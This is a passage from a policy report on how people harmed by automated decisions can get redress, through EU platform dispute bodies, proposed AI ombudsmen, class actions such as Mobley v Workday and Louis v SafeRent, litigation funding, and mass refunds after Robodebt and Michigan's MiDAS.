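The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the complaint body's charges. A user who loses does not have to repay the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to "engage in good faith". Either side can still go to court.

According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The number of disputes has grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the Dublin-based centre received more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. About 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. The centre took 65 days on average to decide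 a case.

| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Saw the content and overturned the decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Did not get the content and found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre highlights that it overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. Most of those reviews concerned posts that a platform had left up, and three groups that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of them. People whose own content had been removed or whose accounts had been suspended succeeded less often. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it could review and about a third of the suspensions, which comes to just under half of the two combined.

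Dispute bodies may differ partly because of how they earn money. Users choose the body and platforms pay for each case, so a body that often sides with users could attract more cases and more fees. User Rights found the platform's assessment wrong in 72.1% of the cases it examined in substance, compared with 59% for the centre. The bodies take different kinds of disputes, so this is weak evidence of bias. A regulator could test for bias by sending the same 100 cases to several bodies and comparing their decisions.

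### Decisions without the content

The dispute bodies cannot force a platform to hand over the disputed post. If the Appeals Centre has not received it after 30 days, the centre may find for the user by default. The platform can ignore that decision, so a user who wins may still be locked out of their account. Missing content affects suspension cases most. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions, but by the end of March 2026 it had reviewed the content in fewer than 150. Sometimes a platform said it could not find the post, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

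YouTube was the extreme case at first. In the centre's first report, which ran from November 2024 to August 2025, it had received no content from YouTube and had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube cited users' privacy, which is a legitimate concern because a suspended account may contain messages and pictures of other people. But the person asking for the review can consent to the use of her own data, and a contract can restrict what the reviewers do with the rest. YouTube later signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre, which by March 2026 had reviewed 227 of YouTube's decisions to leave content up. The two sides could therefore have removed the obstacle before the first complaint arrived.

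Making default decisions binding would give platforms a reason to cooperate, but it would also restore accounts that were rightly suspended. If about a third of disputed suspensions are wrong, as in the small group that the centre could check, about 65 of every 100 accounts restored by default would belong to people who had broken the rules, including some fraudsters. A charge that rises with each missing file would put pressure on the platform without restoring those accounts. A binding default seems easier to justify for a refused loan or benefit, where a wrong approval endangers nobody else.

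Platforms also differ greatly in how they treat decisions that go against them. Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights on how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform gave way early or because it carried out the decision. The share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, although the same law applies to all three. Non-binding decisions can work well, as they do with English councils, but Meta's record shows that a designer can't count on this.

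Early settlement worked better than formal decisions at some companies. User Rights starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and asking it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of completed cases overall, but more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. A designer could easily copy this step, since the complaint body doesn't need to make a finding or have the disputed content.

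Most users never get this far because they do not know that the bodies exist. The centre called them "Europe's best-kept-secret" in 2025. Its chief executive reports that it received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024 and 128 on 28 May 2026, a record for individuals (Hughes, 2026, *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*). Platforms have to tell users about these bodies, but the centre says that none does so clearly enough. TikTok promised improvements by the end of 2025 and then stopped replying.

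By Maynard's figures, platforms rejected about 27.6 million internal appeals in the second half of 2025, or some 55 million a year at that rate. The Appeals Centre's 24,000 disputes amount to about one for every 2,300 rejections, compared with roughly one for every seven at the Financial Ombudsman Service. The comparison is uneven because other dispute bodies also take cases, the centre does not cover every platform, and a deleted comment matters less than a refused insurance claim. But these differences do not easily explain a gap of more than 300 times. British financial firms must name the ombudsman in the rejection letter and obey its decisions. In practice, platforms do not reliably tell users about dispute bodies or follow their decisions.

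The dispute bodies have been more useful for exposing faults in moderation systems. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, most of them in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. The platforms' automated filters had missed these posts, or nobody had assessed them. The centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases where it saw the content. A single user could not have shown that filters work badly in a small language. The centre passed examples to the European Commission, which can require very large platforms to reduce such risks. Across more than 1,000 reviewed disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, the centre overturned the platform's decision 68% of the time. However, it knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had carried out the centre's decision.

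### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

A financial ombudsman cannot help someone rejected by a hiring tool, and a social media dispute body cannot help a rejected tenant, so several writers have proposed an ombudsman for AI. In *AI's Redress Problem*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Ogunleye (2022) called for ways for both individuals and groups to seek redress. According to Route Fifty's summary, *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* (2022), regulators would appoint an ombudsman to settle complaints and keep a public record of AI incidents, so that developers and deployers could learn from each other's mistakes. Consumer groups and researchers would also be able to bring cases, because they had uncovered most of the harmful systems known at the time.

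Pi and Proctor consider two ways to set up an ombudsman service for AI. Existing ombudsmen could hire people who understand AI, or a government could create specialised AI ombudsmen who work closely with the regulator and ombudsman for each sector. They value ombudsmen mainly for being cheaper and faster than courts, and cite surveys in which many consumers said they would not sue however much money they had lost. They do not choose between the two designs, although the choice affects who would be able to complain.

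New York City is considering a body of the second kind. A bill introduced in May 2026 would set up an office of AI oversight inside the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, according to the summary in *NYC Council Introduction 919* (intro.nyc, 2026). The office would take complaints through an online portal that a business's use of AI had violated consumer protection law. It could recommend enforcement, refer complaints to other agencies, publish warnings and propose rules. The bill's sponsor, Julie Won, told a hearing that it would give New Yorkers "a complaint protocol" (Queens Ledger, *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*). The bill was in committee in June.

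Judged on the five points in the table, the office would be free to use, but its summary doesn't mention a deadline, decisions that bind businesses or any power to award complainants anything. It would also be part of the department that received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. A portal would help people whose calls never got through, but not candidates who don't know that a tool screened them.

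The city council had already created a different AI office in November 2025. The GUARD Act covers the city's own systems and requires a public directory of those the office has reviewed, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025). CDO Magazine's *NYC Council Passes Landmark GUARD Act to Regulate Government Use of AI* (2025) reports that the office must also investigate complaints from the public. If the newer bill passes, a New Yorker refused a home would have to know whether a city agency or a private landlord had used the software before she could choose the right office.

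### One AI body or stronger sector bodies

A body that handles only AI complaints depends on people knowing that AI was involved, but someone whose benefit has been stopped looks for the place that deals with benefits. In the Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam's *Letter of Concern* (2026), ombudsman Munish Ramlal tells colleagues in other countries that citizens "rarely complain about digitalisation as such". They complain about repeated checks triggered by an algorithm, or about a chatbot's wrong answer that the government fails to correct.

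The cost of this extra stage is easy to calculate. Take a group of wrongly refused people who are willing to complain to an outside body. Let *k* be the share who know that AI played a part, *a* the share of complaints from this group that an AI ombudsman would put right, and *b* the share that the sector's own ombudsman would put right. The AI ombudsman helps more of them only if

*k* × *a* > *b*

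To take invented figures, suppose the AI ombudsman's experts succeed in 80% of cases and the sector body, which understands models less well, succeeds in 40%. The ombudsman then helps more people only if more than half of the group can use it. If only 30% know that AI was involved, the ombudsman helps 24% of the group and the sector body helps 40%. A notice that names the AI system would raise *k*, the share who know, so the case for a specialised body is stronger where deployers send such notices.

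Where no sector body exists, *b* is zero and almost any AI ombudsman would be an improvement. Most people who are turned down for a job, and many who are turned down by a private landlord, have no sector body to complain to. A single body could also more easily notice that employers, landlords and insurers had all bought a faulty model from the same developer. The proposal for a UK AI regulator raises some of the same questions.

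The other argument for a single body is that it would concentrate expertise, but sector ombudsmen could keep receiving the complaints and share one technical unit with the power to demand records from developers. A £10,000 examination of a model would cost more than eight times what the Financial Ombudsman Service spends on an average case. Spread over 100 complaints about the same model, it would add £100 to each. The unit could turn its findings into a standard set of questions for case handlers. The Financial Ombudsman Service introduced similar guides for three common types of complaint in September 2025, and its staff say they work faster with them.

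The shared unit would need a duty to pass on what it finds. In 2025/26, the Financial Ombudsman Service resolved 224,261 cases but made only 18 formal referrals about financial firms to the regulator. It also shares information informally, so it passes on more than that figure shows, but outsiders cannot tell how often a run of complaints led a firm to change its system. A fixed trigger would be easier to check. For example, the ombudsman could be required to notify the regulator after upholding five complaints with the same cause, and the regulator could be required to publish a reply.

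For every complaint it accepts, an ombudsman can require the organisation to state whether an automated system contributed to the decision, which version it was and who supplied it, so it doesn't have to rely on the complainant for this information. Some of the 158,000 cases waiting at the Financial Ombudsman Service may well involve a faulty model that neither the customer nor the case handler has noticed.

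## Combine many claims into one case

An ombudsman or tribunal that takes complaints one at a time can miss a fault that runs through thousands of them. A collective action deals with the complaints together, but countries differ on who may start one and whether people have to sign up. The same faulty scoring model could therefore lead to a case that covers almost everyone affected in one country and almost nobody in another.

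### How a collective action works

An American class action begins when one or a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, usually with lawyers who advance the costs. The judge then decides whether to certify the class, which lets the case go ahead for the whole group. The group must be too large for separate suits and share at least one question of fact or law. Its representatives must have claims typical of the group and protect everyone's interests. If the class seeks money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. Members of such a class get a notice, and the result binds everyone who does not opt out. If the case fails, the lawyers usually absorb the loss. If it settles, the judge reviews the deal and the lawyers' fee, and the members share what remains after the fee, either automatically or by filling in a claim form.

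In the EU, an organisation brings the case. Since June 2023 the Representative Actions Directive has required member states to let approved bodies, mostly consumer groups, sue businesses for breaching a long list of EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. Individuals don't have to put their names to the case or, with rare exceptions, risk paying the other side's costs. The organisation carries that risk, and it may use an outside funder. Each country chooses between opt-in and opt-out for its own residents, but people who live elsewhere must always opt in to claim money. If the organisation wins compensation, consumers can collect it without bringing a separate case. The directive protects consumers, so it could help a borrower refused by a lender's model but probably not a job applicant or a person whose benefit the state has cut.

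England has several procedures for combining claims. In the most common one for injuries and data breaches, each person files their own claim and joins a register. The court decides the shared issues for everyone on the register, and then the parties negotiate each person's compensation or the court assesses it. The loser pays the winner's legal costs, and claimants who lose normally split the shared costs, so they need insurance or a funder. Only competition law has a true opt-out procedure, which gives lawyers a reason to present a complaint about data as an abuse of market power. One such case against Meta covers about 45 million Facebook users.

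### Opting in and opting out

Few people sign up for a case even when joining is free.

| Case | Rule | People in the case | Rough share of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixed football shirts, England | Opt-in | 130 | Under 0.1% |
| British Airways data breach, England | Opt-in | 16,000 | 4% |
| Volkswagen emissions, England | Opt-in | 91,000 | 8% |
| Typical American class action | Opt-out | Everyone who does not leave | Over 99% |

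The last row relies on a 2004 study by Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller, who found that on average fewer than 1% of class members opted out. The opt-in rates rise with the money at stake, which ranges from about £20 for a shirt to about £2,100 for a car, although law firms also advertised far more to the car owners.

People included in a successful case may still not be paid. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission studied consumer settlements that required a claim form. In the median settlement, 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim. Weighted by the number of notices, the average was 4%, because people claimed less often in the largest cases. The share of affected people who would get money from a successful case is the share included in it multiplied by the share of those who claim.

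| Design | Covered | Paid, if covered | Share who get money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, at British Airways' rate | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Opt-out with a claim form, median case | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| Opt-out with a claim form, weighted average | 99% | 4% | 4% |
| Opt-out with automatic payment | 99% | 95% | 94% |

The 100% and 95% figures are assumptions. An opt-out case with a claim form may pay no more people than an opt-in case, even though it covers about 25 times as many. The large gain comes from combining opt-out with automatic payment, which is possible when the defendant's records show whom it owes.

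### Mobley v Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and every employer rejected him. One feature of the software compares an application with the job posting and labels the match from "strong" to "low". Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its AI discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday says that its customers control hiring and that its tools look only at qualifications, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

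American age discrimination law has its own opt-in procedure. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley notify applicants aged 40 and over whom the AI had assessed and not recommended. She reasoned that the main question, whether the system disadvantages older people, has the same answer for all of them, even if employers gave its output different weight. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

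Joining took some effort. Under the plan in the same court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), applicants would hear of the case through social media, not on Workday's platform. They would list every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020, and an administrator would compare their answers with a confidential list of employers that had switched on the AI features. Employers would learn the names of the applicants who joined, which might deter anyone still hoping to work for them. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

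Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people joined the case. Nobody knows how many were eligible, but if 3 million older applicants were, only about 0.5% joined.

In November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group, which would leave each member to sue alone. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants who have never joined the case. It argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers disclosed did not include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could substitute for missing ages, at least for finding people to notify.

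Workday also points to the plaintiffs' own statements, which describe the same rejections and unanswered applications at 112 employers that used a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence for either side, because most job applications fail anyway. Comparing rejection rates for older and younger applicants, with and without the feature, would reveal much more. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The applicants have not yet won any money or a change to the software.

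### Louis v SafeRent

Mary Louis's case was an opt-out action. SafeRent argued that housing discrimination law did not apply to a company that only scores applicants, but the court largely refused to dismiss the case in July 2023, according to *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*, a page by NCLC, the consumer law centre that helped represent her. That ruling makes it easier to sue a developer.

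Members of this class were much easier to find than Workday's applicants. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required SafeRent to export the contact details of Massachusetts renters whom it had recommended refusing, or accepting only with conditions, because of their scores, so that an administrator could write to them. They had 90 days to claim, and a person without proof of her housing voucher could sign a statement and let the administrator check with the housing authority. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts recorded that no class member objected to the deal. Anyone who ignored the letter got no money and lost the right to sue SafeRent over the same scores.

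The settlement totaled $2,275,000. The judge awarded the lawyers $1,077,548 in fees, or 47%, according to Jurimatic's *Mary Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC, et al*. That was less than the roughly $1.5 million their time was worth at the rates they submitted. Louis and the other lead plaintiff received $10,000 each for their work. ClaimDepot's *SafeRent Solutions $2,275,000 Fair Housing Settlement* put the cost of administration at $110,000 to $135,000. That left just over $1 million for the members. If 400 people shared it equally, each would receive about $2,600, slightly more than a year of the extra $200 a month Louis had to pay in rent.

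SafeRent's changes to its product may matter more than the money. The company promised not to score voucher-holders for five years. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that, to keep this promise, SafeRent must make landlords certify that an applicant does not hold a voucher. The protection depends partly on landlords telling the truth, but the court kept the power to hear disputes about the agreement for those five years.

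### The nH Predict case

UnitedHealth, the largest provider of private Medicare Advantage plans, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They say the insurer stopped paying for his nursing home after a few weeks because of the tool, and that they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died. The proposed class action would cover the company's Medicare Advantage members across the country. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and families but does not decide coverage.

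The complaint alleges that more than 90% of these refusals are reversed when patients appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients do. If both figures are right, appeals correct fewer than two refusals in a thousand, which is a strong argument for a collective case. Like other appeal records, these figures do not show how often the first decisions were wrong, although the complaint suggests that the tool is wrong 90% of the time.

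Medicare law was the main obstacle at first. Patients normally have to finish a long series of appeals before suing, and federal law overrides many state-law claims against these plans. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. He also excused the patients from finishing their appeals, partly because the delay could harm them irreparably. The case then moved to document disclosure, with class certification and any payment still to come.

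The surviving contract claims may suit a class action better than a dispute about medical need would. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. If an algorithm made the decisions instead, the company broke the same promise to every patient. But to award compensation, the court might still have to determine how much care each patient needed.

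### The SyRI ruling

A collective case can challenge a system without asking for money. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud, and officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Several civil-society groups and a trade union federation sued the state. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

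The groups did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because the state did not tell people when it flagged them. The state also kept the risk model secret, and the court counted that against the state, reasoning that nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified. A claim for damages would probably have failed because of the same secrecy.

The ruling protected everyone in the country from further use of SyRI under that law, but it compensated nobody. It also did not forbid the government from linking data to look for fraud, and parliament later passed another data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and found that success was often partial or reversible. It advises campaigners to treat implementing a victory as a separate stage that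 needs continued pressure.

### When claims differ too much

Courts refuse to combine claims when the outcome depends on each person's circumstances. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The court distinguished this from an employer that gives every applicant the same biased test. A shared scoring model looks more like the test, so replacing many managers with one algorithm can make discrimination easier to challenge collectively. Workday argues that its case resembles Wal-Mart's because its customers configure the tools and make their own decisions.

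The credit agency TransUnion used software that compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it wrongly marked 8,185 members of a class action as possible matches. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false alerts. Someone who sues over a wrong AI score may therefore need records showing that a lender or employer received it.

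English law is stricter for data claims. Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued Google for secretly tracking about 4 million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012. He used a procedure that lets one person represent everyone with "the same interest" without asking them to join. To avoid examining each person's losses, he sought the same sum for everyone and suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that the data protection law of the time gave no compensation for a breach alone. Each person had to show financial loss or distress, which required individual evidence.

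The court left open a two-stage case, in which a representative first asks for a ruling that the company broke the law and individuals then claim compensation. But the first stage produces no money, so nobody has a commercial reason to fund it. The court also accepted that one person could claim damages for everyone if they had all lost the same amount, for example through the same wrong charge. That could cover an AI billing system that overcharges every customer by £4, but not a credit model that refuses some people a mortgage and others a phone contract.

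Claimants have tried to avoid the ruling by relying on other laws. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose hospital records DeepMind had received while developing a medical app. He claimed misuse of private information rather than a data protection breach. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because whether a patient could reasonably expect privacy depended on what their record contained and what they had already made public.

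### Contracts that rule out class actions

A company can also stop a class action before anyone is harmed. Many American contracts require customers or workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one person at a time. The Supreme Court upheld these class waivers for consumers in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone, and for employees in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Alexander Colvin estimated from a 2017 survey of employers that more than half of American private-sector workers without a union had to take disputes with their employer to arbitration. Few people arbitrate over small sums. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, counted only about 600 arbitrations a year from 2010 to 2012 across six large financial markets, including credit cards and payday loans.

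These clauses are a bigger obstacle to some AI claims than to others. Louis had no contract with SafeRent, so SafeRent had no clause to rely on. People who use a chatbot or drive for a delivery app have usually accepted the company's terms, but a clause in those terms binds them only if the company showed them the terms properly. According to Bot Mutiny, a federal judge recently refused to order arbitration in a case about automatic renewal of xAI's chatbot subscription, because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

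Some law firms have responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. Companies often promise to pay most of the fees, so the clause can become expensive for them. In 2020 a judge in California ordered DoorDash, a food delivery company, to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. The company's initial fees were $1,900 per courier, or about $9.5 million in total. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 demands over its Alexa voice assistant.

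Companies have since rewritten their clauses to make claims wait in batches, and arbitration providers have cut their upfront fees. In 2024, a federal appeals court refused to enforce one set of batch rules, used by the ticket seller Live Nation, because they were so unfair to customers. Mass arbitration still reaches only people who sign up with a law firm, so its coverage is low, as in an opt-in case. Its decisions are also private and do not bind the company in the next dispute. A law that gives people rights against AI systems could make class waivers unenforceable for those rights. EU consumer law already makes such waivers very hard to enforce.

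### Funders and the Post Office case

Where the losing side must pay the winner's legal costs, a large case needs someone with money to cover both sides' costs if it fails. Commercial litigation funders do this in return for part of the winnings. In *PACCAR* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an agreement giving the funder a percentage of the damages must follow the rules for lawyers paid the same way. Most existing agreements did not, so they were unenforceable. In opt-out competition cases, the law bans percentage agreements altogether.

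Funders rewrote their contracts to take a multiple of the money invested. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2025. The Civil Justice Council, which advises the government, recommended reversing *PACCAR* for past and future agreements and adding light regulation. In December 2025 the government promised to legislate, but only for future agreements. A multiple can be worse for claimants than a percentage. If a funder spends £10 million and is entitled to three times that, it takes all of a £30 million settlement, while a 30% share would give it £9 million. The court can limit the funder's return in an opt-out competition case, but opt-in claimants mostly depend on the contract they signed.

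Legal costs can take most of the money a group case recovers, as they did in the Post Office litigation. In that case, 555 sub-postmasters sued over accounting software that had produced false shortfalls in their branches. The Post Office fought hard, and at one point tried to have the judge removed, before settling for £57.75 million in December 2019. Legal costs and the funder's return took about £46 million. The claimants were left with around £20,000 each, though some had lost their homes and businesses.

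But without the funder there would probably have been no case, and the judgments were worth far more than the settlement. The judge's finding that the software had contained serious bugs helped people overturn their convictions. Government schemes have since paid more than £1 billion, including to people who never joined the case. The share of the settlement owed under the funding agreement was so large partly because the settlement was small compared with the harm. A rule that made a losing defendant pay the funder's return on top of the damages would have left the sub-postmasters with more, but it would also make defending a doubtful claim riskier.

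### Who can lead a case

For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, academics and campaigners about litigation over automated decisions. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and then by recommendation, so the sample leans towards people who favour such cases. Even so, most saw litigation as only one tool among several, and one called it "the last stop".

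The lead plaintiff in an Australian class action is alone liable for the defendant's costs if the case fails, but shares the winnings with the whole group if it succeeds. A funder can agree to cover that risk, but arranging it takes time. The case may last years and expose the plaintiff's private life. One solicitor said, "It takes over your life." Automated systems often affect people with a criminal record, insecure housing or poor health, who have the most to lose from taking on this role. The EU's approach, in which an organisation sues in its own name, removes much of this burden.

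Funding also affects which harms get to court. Interviewees said that funders prefer claims that can win large damages, such as negligence. Australian discrimination cases produce small awards, and courts expect evidence about a prejudiced person, which is a poor fit for cases about algorithms. One litigator found it easier to prove that a hospital was negligent than that it was racist, even when prejudice had caused the negligence. Some lawyers therefore attach an untested argument about an algorithm to a conventional claim that can pay for the case.

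A defendant can also end a promising case by paying the person who brought it, and a client who needs money now can hardly be blamed for accepting. Interviewees saw such settlements as one reason Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted so long. Their main proposals were to limit the costs that a public interest claimant can be ordered to pay, give legal centres more money, and create a shared system for spotting patterns in complaints. Fraser and Stardust point out that English courts can already cap costs in some public interest cases, and that this has not led to a flood of claims.

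Finding enough lawyers can be difficult even in the United States. In January 2026, after the judge in the Workday case accused Mobley's lawyers of unreasonable delays, they disputed this and said they were talking to other firms and the AARP Foundation, a charity for older people, about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). Congress bars federally funded legal aid offices from taking class actions.

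### Whether lawyers gain more than members

Critics say that collective actions mainly enrich lawyers, and some cases support this. SafeRent's settlement paid the lawyers slightly more than all the renters together. In an English opt-out case about overpriced train tickets, one rail company agreed to pay up to £25 million, but passengers claimed only about £216,000. In one American settlement covering about 40 million people, the administrator expected to pay fewer than 0.4% of them. More than 220,000 of one batch of 274,000 claims looked suspicious, so a claim form can attract fraud while deterring eligible people.

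Results look better across larger samples of settlements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined five years of American settlements over financial products, worth about $2.7 billion in total. Lawyers' fees and expenses took about 18%. The settlements covered at least 160 million people, and at least 34 million of them, about a fifth, received cash. That is well above the usual claims rate because many companies paid people automatically. The lawyers' share tends to be highest in small cases such as Louis's, since proving that a model discriminates costs about the same for 400 people as for 400,000.

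Looking only at what members receive also misses the effect on the defendant. Suppose a faulty model costs 400,000 people £100 each, and repairing it would cost the company £5 million. If 4% of them join an opt-in case and win, the company pays £1.6 million, which is less than the repair. If it lost an opt-out case, it would owe £40 million, so repairing the model is much cheaper, even if most of the money never reaches the people harmed. The company has this incentive only if it cannot keep unclaimed money. If it pays only the 9% who send in a form, it owes £3.6 million and again has no financial reason to fix the model.

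Nobody has measured this deterrent effect well for AI systems. The risk of a very large payout can also push a company to settle a weak claim, which is one reason judges examine a class before certifying it. Changes to a system are easier to verify than deterrence. SafeRent's changes will protect voucher-holders who apply after the settlement, even if they have never heard of Louis.

A legislature or judge can reduce the conflict between lawyers and members by basing the lawyers' fee on the money that members actually collect, so that a confusing claim form also lowers their pay. Automatic payment goes further, as in a settlement with Home Partners, an American landlord. Tenants could get a basic payment without doing anything and needed a claim form only for extra repair costs, according to the *Class Action Settlement Notice*. A lender or benefits agency that has kept records of its automated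 decisions could usually pay people in the same way.

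## Compensate people who never complained

Complaints, appeals and lawsuits depend on somebody coming forward. An organisation that has kept records of its automated decisions can instead reopen every decision that involved a faulty system, or refund money automatically. In some industries, a regulator can order it to do so.

This kind of correction has four requirements. The organisation must still have the records, including the data the system used and what it decided. The records must identify the people affected and include their current addresses and preferably bank details. Someone must establish that the system was at fault, because a mistake about one borrower does not justify reopening everyone else's case. A court, regulator or minister must be able to order repayment, unless the organisation is willing to pay. Benefits agencies usually meet the first two requirements, since they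 have already paid the people concerned. An employer may have deleted old job applications, and could not give the applicants the jobs even if it had kept them.

The largest corrections so far have involved fairly simple automated systems. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules to wage records, while the Dutch tax authority combined strict rules with a risk score. A fault in a fixed rule is easier to prove than one in a machine-learning model, because anyone who can read the rule can work out what it does in each case. Victims of newer systems could therefore wait longer for correction than these victims did.

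### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly across the year and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a possible debt. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then claims benefits in the second half and correctly reports no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden six months of earnings. She would have to find old payslips to show that she owed nothing.

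Individual appeals exposed the mistake early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they did not bind later cases. The government never appealed against them, which avoided a public ruling from a higher level. The people who had appealed no longer owed their debts, but the system kept issuing new ones.

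Legal aid lawyers in Victoria then looked for a test case. In February 2019 they sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the government cancelled her debt before a court could rule on the method. The government had seized a tax refund of about A$1,700 from their second client, Deanna Amato. It cancelled her debt too, but her case continued. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that the debt had no lawful basis.

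That order covered one person, but the government could no longer defend the other debts. In May 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 of them. People did not have to appeal or prove what they had earned, because the agency knew whom it had charged and how much it had collected. The first refunds went out in July 2020, more than three years after Carney's first ruling.

A class action began in November 2019. The government settled a year later, agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. It had already promised most of the repayment, so the lawsuit mainly added the A$112 million, which group members received in 2022.

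After the royal commission reported in 2023, the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement in 2024 and won a second one. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, while the scandal affected about 450,000 people. If everyone registered is eligible, they will receive an average of A$3,800 each.

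Unlike the refunds, this money goes only to people who asked for it. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned group members that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that the agency sent the notices by post, email, text message or its online inbox, and that late registration closed on 15 May. So the agency had some way of contacting the people it left to register themselves. About 28% of those affected registered, a much higher rate than in most American settlements with claim forms, but up to 325,000 people will get no share.

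Registration benefited those who registered because the settlement total was fixed, and dividing it among 450,000 people would have given each only about A$1,060. Payment for distress or lost opportunities also depends on facts missing from the agency's records. But the settlement offers a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, so a smaller fixed sum could have gone to everyone automatically, with registration only for people who wanted an assessment. The settlement also sets aside up to A$60 million for running the scheme, or up to A$480 for each person who registered.

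Claimants who chose the fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments after individual assessments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, its automated claims system, in October 2013. The software compared records from workers and employers and issued fraud findings, often without a person checking them. Some of its mistakes resembled Robodebt's. In those cases, employers had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned the money in the weeks they claimed benefits.

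Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that people had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran who had received $8,946, faced a bill of more than $50,000. The agency sent many findings to old addresses, and anyone who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to a hearing. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

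Lawyers for the accused did the most to expose the fault. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that when claimants began to challenge the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence of fraud. The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several of the accused sued in federal court in 2015. In August 2015, the agency stopped letting the software make decisions alone. Government Technology describes records indicating that officials should have known of the data problem more than a year earlier.

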